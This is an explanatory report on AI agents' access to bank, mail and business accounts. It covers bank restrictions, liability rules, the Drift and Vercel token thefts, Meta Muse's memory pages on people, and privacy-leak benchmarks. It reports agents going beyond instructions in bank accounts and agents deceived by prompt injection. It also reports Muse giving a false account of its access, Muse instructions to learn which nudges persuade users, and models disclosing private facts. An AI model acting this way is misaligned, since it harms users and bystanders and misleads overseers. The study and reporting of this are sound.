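JPMorgan and Citi later changed their terms as well. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives October 27 as the effective date of JPMorgan's new agreement, but National Law Review gives January 1, 2027. Citi's new agreement took effect in November. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that PNC and Citizens made similar changes.

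Bank of America told customers never to share a password with an AI agent. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on October 14 that the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

### Reports of agents inside accounts

On October 22, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that banks had detected agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some of the agents had apparently gone beyond their instructions or contacted customer service centres.

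According to Gulf News, two people familiar with the situation confirmed the banks' restrictions to Reuters that day. But EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections. Morgan Stanley had also started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue ones on its systems.

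Madison Mills, a reporter at Axios, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that "a lot of cases" would just be customers giving their passwords to agents that the bank hadn't vetted. A banking source similarly cautioned Reuters that such activity isn't automatically unauthorised.

Neither the Axios nor the Reuters report established that any customer had lost money. Losses may have occurred, though, since a bank can't easily tell whether a transfer was what the customer wanted. Few figures are available, but Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. That is very few for a large broker, but it includes only the attempts that Schwab detected.

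### What the bank sees when an agent signs in

The banks have a technical complaint that doesn't depend on those reports. An agent with a customer's password has all her permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of its actions. If she later disputes a $900 transfer, the bank's records show that someone signed in as her and sent it, but they may not show whether she sent it herself, the agent misunderstood her, or a malicious web page deceived the agent.

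Banks already have a better arrangement for human helpers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets an account owner appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper, who gets a separate username and password. The owner can limit some helpers to viewing the account. If the bookkeeper makes a transfer, the bank can see whose login it came from.

Schwab has blocked some agents that log in as the customer, so banks can recognise at least some of them. National Law Review therefore overstates the problem when it describes an agent with the customer's password as "indistinguishable from the customer" to the bank's systems. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, was more careful, saying that the bank blocks services based on password sharing when it can, according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026).

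National Law Review also argues that this kind of access defeats multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The second proof still helps against a thief who has only the password. But if the customer enters the code and then hands the session to her agent, passing the check no longer shows that she is the one using the account.

### A connection that can only read

An open banking connection gives the agent narrower access than the customer's login does. Muse's connection through Plaid lets users share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. An agent with this access could notice a rent increase but couldn't pay the rent.

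| | The customer's password | A read-only connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can see | Whatever the customer can see | The data she chooses to share |
| What it can do | Whatever the customer can do | Read |
| Who appears to be using the account | The customer | An outside app |
| How she ends the access | She changes her password | She disconnects the app |

JPMorgan spent five years moving outside apps to such connections. Many had relied on screen scraping, in which software signs in as the customer and copies the page's contents. The bank eventually announced that it was routing all the apps' requests through its own interface, which would show customers which apps used their data and which accounts they shared, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan Chase says it has fully eliminated screen scraping*. But agents have given people a new reason to share their passwords,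 and NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* reports that in October 2026 Barnum was again complaining about screen scraping services.

Like Gmail's read-only scope, a read-only bank connection doesn't control where the data goes after the agent reads it. Bank transactions can reveal a person's employer, doctor and landlord, and a deceived agent could leak this information without moving any money.

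A bank can also let agents do more than read account data without accepting a shared password. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers can use these assistants to set up savings plans and place trades, but the customer must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A deceived assistant might therefore propose a bad investment, but it couldn't send the customer's savings to someone else.

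### Who pays for a mistaken transfer

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the new terms. This exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

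Suppose a customer gives an agent her password on Monday, and that the exception applies to AI agents.

| Day | What happens | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | The agent sends $500 to the wrong person | Authorised, because she gave it access |
| Wednesday | She tells the agent to stop | No effect on the bank, which doesn't know |
| Thursday | The agent sends another $500 | Still authorised |
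| Friday | She tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission | The exception ends |
| Next Monday | The agent sends a third $500 | Unauthorised, so Regulation E limits her loss |

She would probably have to cover the first $1,000 herself. Telling the agent to stop would not protect her legally, and it did not protect Summer Yue's inbox either.

No court or regulator has decided whether the exception applies to AI agents. *Agentic AI Payments*, a January 2026 paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, warned only that customers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The paper describes the exception in terms of giving access to another person, so a customer could argue that it doesn't cover software. That argument could hurt her case, because the bank might reply that she made the transfer herself, using a tool.

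The banks are trying to settle the matter in their favour with new terms. JPMorgan's agreement forbids customers from sharing their login details and lets the bank treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. According to More, this applies even when the agent does the opposite of what the customer asked.

Wells Fargo's terms similarly treat an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification", as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank says it won't monitor what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them through prompt injection.

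Some of these terms predate AI agents. Wells Fargo's May agreement already treated a human delegate's transactions as authorised, including those the owner "did not want or intend", until the owner told the bank to end the delegate's access and the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act.

Wells Fargo places an unusual burden of proof on its customers, who must revoke an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank may not know. That is a fair reason to require notice, but most people wouldn't think to save proof that they had disconnected an app. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop, but it carried on anyway.

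Her safest course would be to tell the bank in writing, keep a copy and change her password. Bank of America advises anyone who has shared a password to change it immediately and check recent transactions.

Citi's terms go further and allow the bank to treat anything done with login details leaked from the AI company as authorised by the customer. As Realtid describes it, Regulation E's exception covers someone the customer gave access to. She gave her password to the agent, not to the thief, so Citi's leak term looks like the weakest of the new terms if a customer challenges it.

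All these terms apply only as far as the law allows. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Business customers have less protection because Regulation E generally covers only personal accounts.

### The unsettled rule on sharing data

Federal rules could have made the narrower connections a right. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that required banks to share account data, free of charge and through a dedicated interface, with third parties the customer had authorised.

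Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline for the largest banks, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. Meanwhile, the CFPB had begun reconsidering the rule, and in August 2026 it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. The CFPB had not published a final version when National Law Review described the banks' measures.

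The open questions include who can act as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. Data companies, including Plaid, have already agreed to pay JPMorgan for access, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase reaches paid data access agreements with aggregators*.

If the 2024 rule returned unchanged, it would make it harder for a bank to refuse an agent that only reads account data. It might not help a customer who wants an agent to pay her bills, because the rule was mainly about sharing data.

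### Security, deposits and the choice of a helper

The case against shared passwords is strong, but some evidence people cite for a wider ban is weaker. Hong's article mentions a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped criminals breach at least 27 organisations. The campaign is a good reason for banks to improve their defences against hostile software, but it is weak evidence of how often a customer's own assistant misbehaves.

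Banks could also lose money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%. On a $10,000 balance, the customer would earn between $330 and $500 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

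A read-only agent can point out a better rate, but the customer has to move the money herself, and many people won't get round to it. According to The Paypers (2026), JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, a tool that moves customers' money to earn a higher return, so the bank evidently sees some value in letting its own software do this job.

The security problem is real despite that interest, which is a reason to judge the banks by what they offer in place of shared passwords. JPMorgan says it wants to support secure connections for agents but has set no date for letting them do more than read data.

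Soon after the Axios report, the investor David Sacks defended customers who share their passwords with agents. He said they were "in no way" carrying out cyberattacks, and that banks should support agents that act on a user's instructions (The Blaze, *Banks warn customers*, 2026). His example was American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. But he also called read-only access a sensible interim step, and urged caution about giving agents full control through a customer's password. He and the banks therefore seem to disagree mainly about how soon something better should replace passwords.

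The customer's claim seems strongest for tasks she could already delegate to a person. If Wells Fargo can give a bookkeeper a separate login with limited powers, it could in principle do the same for an agent. National Law Review suggests that banks consider something similar, with permissions and limits for each agent.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the site's consent

Amazon is in a similar dispute over shopping agents. It has sent enforcement demands to Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. In September 2026 it also blocked the agent Muse, which it said appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

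In both disputes, the customer has agreed to let the agent use the account, but the company has not. Amazon argues that its customers accepted its conditions of use and that an unauthorised agent violates them. A customer might reply that the account is hers and that she can ask anyone she likes to do her shopping.

Banks have a better argument than Amazon for requiring their own consent as well as the customer's. A bank may have to investigate and perhaps repay the money if an agent empties a savings account, whereas a customer can usually return a coffee maker that an agent bought by mistake. Amazon also has a commercial reason to want people to browse its site themselves, since an agent may compare its prices with other shops'.

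### Poppy and the problem of honest agents

Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, short for Personal Agent Protocol. Sierra says the standard will cover how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company on any kind of task, "from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage".

If banks adopted Poppy, it could resolve part of their technical complaint. A bank that knew when an agent was acting could record the agent's transfers separately, apply a lower limit to them and block the agent without locking out the customer.

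But the makers of agents have little reason to adopt the standard until banks give agents that identify themselves some useful access. JPMorgan's terms already require agents to identify themselves, mark their traffic as automated and answer truthfully when the bank checks whether they are human. An agent that obeys is easy to block, and it might have got through by pretending to be the customer. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with people's finances if more banks shut agents out.

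Poppy also wouldn't show that an agent was doing what its user wanted. An agent tricked by a fake invoice could identify itself correctly and still pay a criminal, so the bank would need to limit the amount or ask the customer about a new payee.

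## Stolen access tokens: what revocation can and cannot undo

A bank customer who used a token to give an agent access to her account can revoke that agent's access alone, without changing her password, but revocation affects only what happens afterwards. In August 2025, an attacker spent about eleven days copying companies' data with stolen tokens, and nobody revoked the tokens until two days after the copying ended.

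### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent, made by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales records and support requests. Drift's servers therefore held access tokens for many companies' accounts.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Anyone holding a valid token could present it directly to Salesforce without deceiving the Drift chatbot, so approval prompts and injection filters in Drift would have made no difference.

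Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, set out Google's findings. Together with Salesloft's notices and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 8–18 | The attacker exports data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The attacker reads mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts |
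| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| August 27–28 | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift, then to all Salesloft products |
| August 28 | Google announces that it has revoked the tokens for Drift Email |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift returns |

The mailbox tokens remained valid for about 19 days after the attacker used them, a week longer than the Salesforce tokens. Salesloft at first believed that the theft affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. But Elastic, a search-software company, found that one of its email accounts was exposed while its Salesforce data was untouched. The attacker also had tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

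Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were. The true number is probably between the two, since some victims may not have disclosed it and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

The stolen data included customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials, because the attacker searched the data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake.

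### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how it was organised. On August 17, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23.

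Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft's August 20 notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. A customer could have reconnected the chatbot without looking into it further.

Reconnecting also put new tokens on Drift's servers. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, later concluded that the intrusion lasted from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft doesn't report that the attacker took any of the new tokens, but it would have been safer to secure the servers before asking customers to reconnect.

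Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, says attacks like this often go unnoticed because the attacker uses only access that someone has already granted. In this case, though, the attacker's requests were visibly different because they came from outside the known set of network addresses that Drift used. Cloudflare recommends restricting the addresses from which outside products can connect, which could have blocked these requests unless the attacker also managed to send them through Drift's servers.

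A narrower scope would have helped too. A chatbot that greets visitors may need to create a support case, but it probably doesn't need to export all the existing ones.

### From an AI office tool to Vercel

The breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, began with permissions an employee granted to AI Office Suite. Context.ai released this consumer product in June 2025, and its agents could write documents and act in a user's other apps. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

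In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon environment. It hired investigators, told one customer, and shut down both the environment and the product. It did not learn until April that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

Shutting down a product doesn't revoke the grants its users gave it. Google keeps its own record of each grant, so a copied token can keep working after the product's servers are offline.

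According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that an app reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. These variables were not marked "sensitive", an option customers can use so that nobody can read the values back. Vercel does not say how many customers were affected, only that they were a "limited subset" plus a small number of accounts it identified later.

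Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's Google settings let an employee grant such broad access. Both seem right, since the break-in exposed the token and Vercel's settings determined how much the token could access. Neither company explains how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the whole Google account.

### What each step stops

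A person who wants to cut off an agent may need several steps, because it can hold more than one kind of access.

1. **Disconnect the app on the service's own account page.** This ends the grant. Deleting the app from a phone may not, because the service finds out only if the app sends it a revocation request.
2. **Revoke the refresh token.** Disconnecting the app should do this automatically. The agent, or a thief with a copy of the token, can then no longer get new access tokens. Revoking only an access token isn't enough, as the identity-software company Curity explains, because a live refresh token can obtain another without the user.
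3. **Wait for existing access tokens to expire.** Some services can cancel them immediately, but others can't.
4. **End the browser sessions.** An agent in a signed-in browser uses the browser's cookies, so revoking OAuth tokens may have no effect on it.
5. **Change the password.** This stops an agent that knows the old one from signing in again. It may not close sessions that are already open, and although Google also cancels tokens for reading mail at this point, other services may not.

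The second and third steps are separate because *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

If an agent knows an account's password, the owner should change the password before ending the sessions, or the agent can sign back in. If the agent could read the owner's email, the owner should secure the mailbox first, because reset links for other accounts arrive there.

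API keys, the fixed strings that some services issue instead of OAuth tokens, must be revoked separately. Salesloft invalidated the stolen OAuth tokens by changing Drift's own credentials, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel the key at that service themselves.

### Forty minutes after noon

Some access tokens are self-contained, meaning they include their scope, their expiry time and a digital signature from the authorization server that issued them. A mail server can check all this without contacting the authorization server. The check is fast, but it doesn't show whether the owner has revoked the grant.

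Suppose a mail assistant receives a one-hour token at 11:40, a thief copies it, and the owner disconnects the assistant at noon.

| Time | Event | Server checks only signature and expiry | Server also asks whether the token is still valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:40 | The assistant receives the token | Token works | Token works |
| 12:00 | The owner revokes the grant | Token still works | Token stops working |
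| 12:20 | The thief asks for mail | Server hands it over | Server refuses |
| 12:40 | The token expires | Token stops working | No change |

In both cases the refresh token stops working at noon, so nobody can get another access token. But the Cloudflare export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a thief could complete eleven exports of that length in the 40 minutes before 12:40.

### Three ways to close the gap

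The simplest remedy is to shorten token lifetimes. If tokens last five minutes, a stolen one can work for at most five minutes after the owner revokes the grant. *Revoking Access*, a guide for OAuth developers, gives this limit as the main reason to keep self-contained tokens very short-lived. Shorter lifetimes also increase traffic, since an assistant that runs all day needs 288 five-minute tokens instead of 24 one-hour tokens.

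With a central check, the mail server verifies the token with the authorization server on every call, so a revoked token fails the next time anyone uses it. This adds a request to each call, and mail access may stop if the authorization server is down. *Revoking Access* also describes a middle option in which the authorization server sends the mail server a list of revoked tokens, so a stolen token works after revocation only until the next list arrives.

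*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request for a service to revoke all of a user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again. An employer's sign-in system could send it to every connected service after an account is stolen. The proposal is another Internet-Draft, and this version was due to expire on August 29, 2026.

Parecki's request doesn't fully solve the noon problem, because cancelling access tokens is optional. A successful reply means only that the service has started revoking. A later "Session Revoked" message can confirm that it has finished, if both sides support this. Anyone who stole the ability to send the request could also log people out of their accounts, so Parecki recommends limiting which users each sender can affect.

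None of the three would have protected Cloudflare's data, because nobody revoked the tokens until three days after the export. Five-minute access tokens wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker had stolen refresh tokens and could have kept using them to get new access tokens. A signal from Salesloft to Google on August 20 might have cut off access to the mailboxes eight days earlier, but Salesloft would first have had to suspect that the theft went beyond Salesforce. Even that signal would have come too late to stop the only mailbox access that Google dated, which happened on August 9.

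Companies can test whether revocation works before an attack happens. In its July 2026 advice on agents, Microsoft recommends practising it, including disabling the agent's identity and replacing its credentials. It also recommends that each connected service check the agent's permissions on every call.

### Data that has already left

Revoking a token doesn't retrieve data that an attacker has already copied. Larsen, one of the researchers behind Google's advisory, warned that the attacker might already have the data even though the stolen Drift tokens no longer worked. The Hacker News (2026) reported that after the Vercel breach, someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. Closing the employee's account would not delete a buyer's copy.

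The owner of stolen data can still make some of it useless by replacing the keys and tokens it contains. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. Vercel told its customers to replace their keys before deleting their projects, because a stolen key might still open a database elsewhere even after a project was deleted.

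Someone whose mailbox has leaked has to look for passwords and keys in the copied mail and change any that still work. But they can't make other private information, such as the contents of a medical letter, secret again. Disconnecting the mailbox from the agent also may not delete what the agent has stored from it.

### Why forgotten grants pile up

People usually connect an app because they need it, and the consent screen takes a minute. When they stop using the app, it can keep renewing its access without them, so nothing reminds them that it still has access.

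Lodderstedt and colleagues designed their revocation request partly so that an app could cancel its own access when the user logs out or uninstalls it, leaving no valid grant that the user doesn't know about. But this depends on the app's developer, who gains little from it and may have gone out of business. Google's six-month inactivity limit doesn't help if the user has abandoned an assistant that is still running, because the assistant keeps using its access.

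With expiry by default, a grant would end unless the user renewed it. Suppose someone tries one new app a month and loses interest in each within days. After three years, 36 apps could still have access to their accounts, compared with only about three if every grant ended after 90 days.

The drawback is more consent screens. A person who regularly uses five apps would have to renew about 20 grants a year, and might start approving them without reading. An assistant could also lose access overnight and miss a bill, so services would need to warn people before a grant expires. Even so, 20 requests a year seems a small burden compared with the approval prompts that agents already produce.

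A 90-day limit might have prevented the Vercel breach. If the employee had tried AI Office Suite in the summer of 2025 and then forgotten it, the grant would have ended well before the March 2026 break-in. Context.ai doesn't say when the employee signed up or whether they were still using the product. The limit would have helped much less in the Drift case, because companies were using the chatbot daily and would have renewed its access.

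Expiry is more useful against active theft when the riskiest permissions expire soonest. Microsoft suggests giving an agent few permissions by default, adding more for a particular task, and removing those automatically when the task ends. A mail assistant could keep read access for 90 days but get permission to send mail for only an hour at a time. A thief who copied its tokens while it lacked permission to send could read the mail until someone noticed or the grant expired, but couldn't send any.

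## Memory: what an agent learns about its user and other people

When an owner disconnects a mailbox, the agent can't fetch more mail, but it may keep the notes it made from mail it has already read. Those notes are part of its accumulated context, which is everything an agent has stored about a person from messages, files and past tasks.

In early October 2026, WIRED and TIME each used the internal instructions of Meta's Muse to report on how it builds up this context. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which relays WIRED's findings, the security researcher Karan Joshi obtained the instructions by asking Muse, in an ordinary chat, to copy and share its own files. Meta says this access is intentional, and users can open the same files in Muse's file browser.

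### A page for every person

The instructions set up an hourly process that creates "a page for every person in the user's life", including family, friends, colleagues and people the user only follows on social media. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) lists the fixed headings on each page, including facts, history, things in common and unfinished business. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that the pages also cover how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Muse draws on chats with its user and on the messages and emails it has read.

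Muse keeps notes on the user too. The instructions tell it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which prompts get a response. One example TIME found reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Muse also analyses each day's conversations overnight.

All of this is what Meta has told Muse to do. The line about nudges is a sample in a prompt, not evidence that Muse wrote it about a real person. The Tom's Guide reporter, Amanda Caswell, asked her own Muse what it had collected. Its answer included her job, where she lived and that she had three children in a "soccer family", but no names for anyone outside her household. She had connected few accounts, so a user with years of mail connected would probably get a longer answer. She also relied on Muse's description of its own files. The file browser would have been better evidence, because by Meta's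 account Muse gave Jason Aten a false explanation of what it could read on his Mac.

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts told WIRED that any useful agent needs context about its user and the people around them. With that context, Muse can recognise that an invoice comes from the plumber the user hired earlier, or remember which flowers a partner likes. The instructions also tell Muse to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a missing one.

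TIME found another instruction for agents on different virtual machines to "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Cross (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly*, says this directly contradicts Meta's promise to isolate each user's machine. That seems too strong, because Meta says it uses the lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between machines. Still, a lesson about when nudges persuade people comes from somebody's private conversations. Meta uses people's interactions to improve its AI by default. Users can turn this off, but Meta doesn't explain in its UK guide whether that also stops the lessons.

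### People who never signed up

Infobae points out that only the person who installed Muse controls these pages. Someone who has never used Muse can't see the page about them, correct it or find out that it exists. A user can tell Muse to forget a person, so a non-user's best option is to ask each friend who uses Muse to do so.

Caswell notes that none of this shows Meta building one central profile of each non-user. If five of your friends use Muse, there could be five separate pages about you, and Meta says that no agent can read another's. Meta also says that it doesn't link information about non-users from outside sources to a Meta account, or store it in a way that lets the company reasonably tell whose it is. That is hard to reconcile with a page devoted to one contact, unless Meta means only what the company itself can see, not what is stored on the user's machine.

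People have long kept notes about their friends, and Joshi accepts that chatbots commonly record basic social facts. He was struck by the combination of this design in Muse with Meta's history and its access to social media. Muse also differs from a diary, which someone has to decide to write in. If you tell a friend about a quarrel with your sister, you expect the friend to remember it, but you probably don't expect software to file it under your name within the hour.

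### A receipt, a scan and a message to a manager

Suppose an agent can read a woman's mail and calendar and can write to her manager. In March it stores a pharmacy receipt for folic acid. In April it stores a calendar entry that reads "Scan, Thursday 10:00". Then she tells it, "Let my manager know I'll be out on Thursday morning."

An agent that knows a woman takes folic acid and is having a scan might infer that she is pregnant, though neither fact would suggest it alone. Trying to be helpful, the agent might mention this to her manager to explain an absence. She may not have told anyone yet. The guess may also be wrong, because doctors prescribe folic acid alongside methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, and the scan might be of her hands. Her manager would then believe something false about her, and she might never learn where the belief came from.

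The same example contains three risks that grow as an agent stores more:

- Separate facts combine into new ones. Neither the pharmacy nor the hospital calendar entry mentioned a pregnancy.
- A fact given for one purpose turns up in another. She needed the calendar entry to get to the hospital on time, and the agent used it to write to her employer.
- One breach exposes more. An agent with no memory holds only the mail it is working on, but a thief who copies this agent's memory, as NebuSec's researchers could with Muse's, gets months of material, already sorted by person and with the agent's conclusions attached.

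Each permission in the example is reasonable, and a policy that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow the message.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 law review article, explains what went wrong. Nissenbaum judges privacy by whether information flows in the way people expect in the setting where they shared it, whereas many other accounts sort information into public and private. The answer depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared, such as a doctor's duty of confidence. A patient keeps her privacy when she tells her midwife about a pregnancy, but loses it if the midwife tells the patient's manager.

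| What the agent knows | Where it fits | What the manager needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She bought folic acid | Between her and the pharmacy or her doctor | Nothing |
| She has a scan on Thursday at 10:00 | Between her and the hospital | That she will be out that morning |
| She may be pregnant | Nowhere yet, because she hasn't told anyone | Nothing |

A good message needs only part of one stored fact. The agent has to leave out the rest without the user telling it to, and models often fail at this.

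### CIMemories: the same fact for different readers

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured this failure. Their benchmark came from FAIR, Meta's own research lab, about ten months before Muse's launch. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers use a program that makes up names, ages and addresses to create ten fictional adults. They draw several life events for each from a prepared list, such as a promotion or a partner's infidelity. A language model then writes an average of 147 facts per person to fit, covering health, money, housing, legal trouble and other subjects.
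2. Each person gets about 46 writing tasks. A task has a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord.
3. GPT-5 labels each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It answers as three kinds of people, one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers keep a label only if all three agree. On average, a task has about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.
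4. The model under test receives all of the person's facts and writes the message, five times per task. Another model checks which facts the message states in full.

The violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where they are inappropriate. A divorce case number that leaks to the landlord counts once, whether it appears in one message or twenty. A model could avoid every violation by writing nothing, so a second score, completeness, measures the average share of necessary facts that the message includes.

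| Model | Violations over five runs | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out the most information that the recipient needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues' examples of leaks include a landlord learning that a tenant's nursing licence is suspended and a loan officer learning how much weight an applicant has lost.

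GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. This doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. The score counts every fact that has ever leaked, so it can't fall as tasks are added, and the finding is how fast it climbs. If a fact has a 5% chance of leaking each time the model writes a message, the chance that it leaks at least once in five attempts is:

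1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 23%

If GPT-5 had the same 9.6% chance of leaking every fact in one pass through the tasks, five passes would expose about 40% of the facts, by the formula above. The actual figure was 25.1%, which suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others rarely do.

Models often recognised which subject was relevant but shared too much within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Telling it to put privacy first reduced violations but also made it leave out necessary facts. Larger models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before it answered helped more, with little loss of completeness.

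These results come from invented people, single messages and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often Muse or a current model would leak. GPT-5 produced the labels, which may not match human norms. But GPT-5 also leaked facts that it had labelled inappropriate when asked directly, so it seems to have failed to apply the norm during a task.

Later work suggests that training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to decide what to disclose and kept its violations on this benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), however, found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agent's maker would therefore need to repeat the privacy tests after each update.

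### MemJoin: facts that become sensitive together

In CIMemories, each sensitive fact is already in memory as a complete sentence. The folic acid example is harder because no stored fact mentions a pregnancy. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for cases like this.

In one illustration, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code used to book it. Later, the user comes across a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The user then asks for a packing list for the next appointment. The agent now has enough information to mention counselling in the list, although the list doesn't need it.

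MemJoin has 288 invented cases of this kind. Yang and colleagues checked that the full history reveals the sensitive connection and that no single session does. They then tested six memory systems, programs that choose what to save from past sessions and what to give the model later. In the main test, the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers and was told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole connection.

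| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Answers that refused all or part of the task | Helpfulness, from 0 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No history | 0% | 53.1% | 0.94 |
| LangMem, the system with the fewest disclosures | 5.9% | 9.7% | 1.68 |
| A-Mem, the system with the most disclosures | 13.9% | 7.2% | 1.82 |
| The full history | 22.9% | 3.9% | 1.83 |

LangMem looks much safer than A-Mem, seemingly because it loses information. It passed on all the relevant facts in only about 60% of trials, while A-Mem always did. When the model had all the facts, it disclosed the connection in about 14% of answers with either system. LangMem would presumably also lose facts the user wanted it to keep.

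A-Mem's answers were about as helpful as those given with the full history, but they disclosed considerably less. All six systems also disclosed more when Yang and colleagues gave the model everything in storage instead of the few items that seemed relevant. Giving a model less to read therefore reduces disclosure, but the model tested was small, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a leading commercial agent would disclose.

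MemJoin also shows why an agent can't just refuse to store sensitive facts. When the agent saves the booking code, it hasn't yet seen the directory entry that explains it, so it can't tell that the code is sensitive. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly as facts accumulate. Someone with 147 stored facts, the CIMemories average, has 10,731 pairs. Most pairs reveal nothing, but nobody could check them all.

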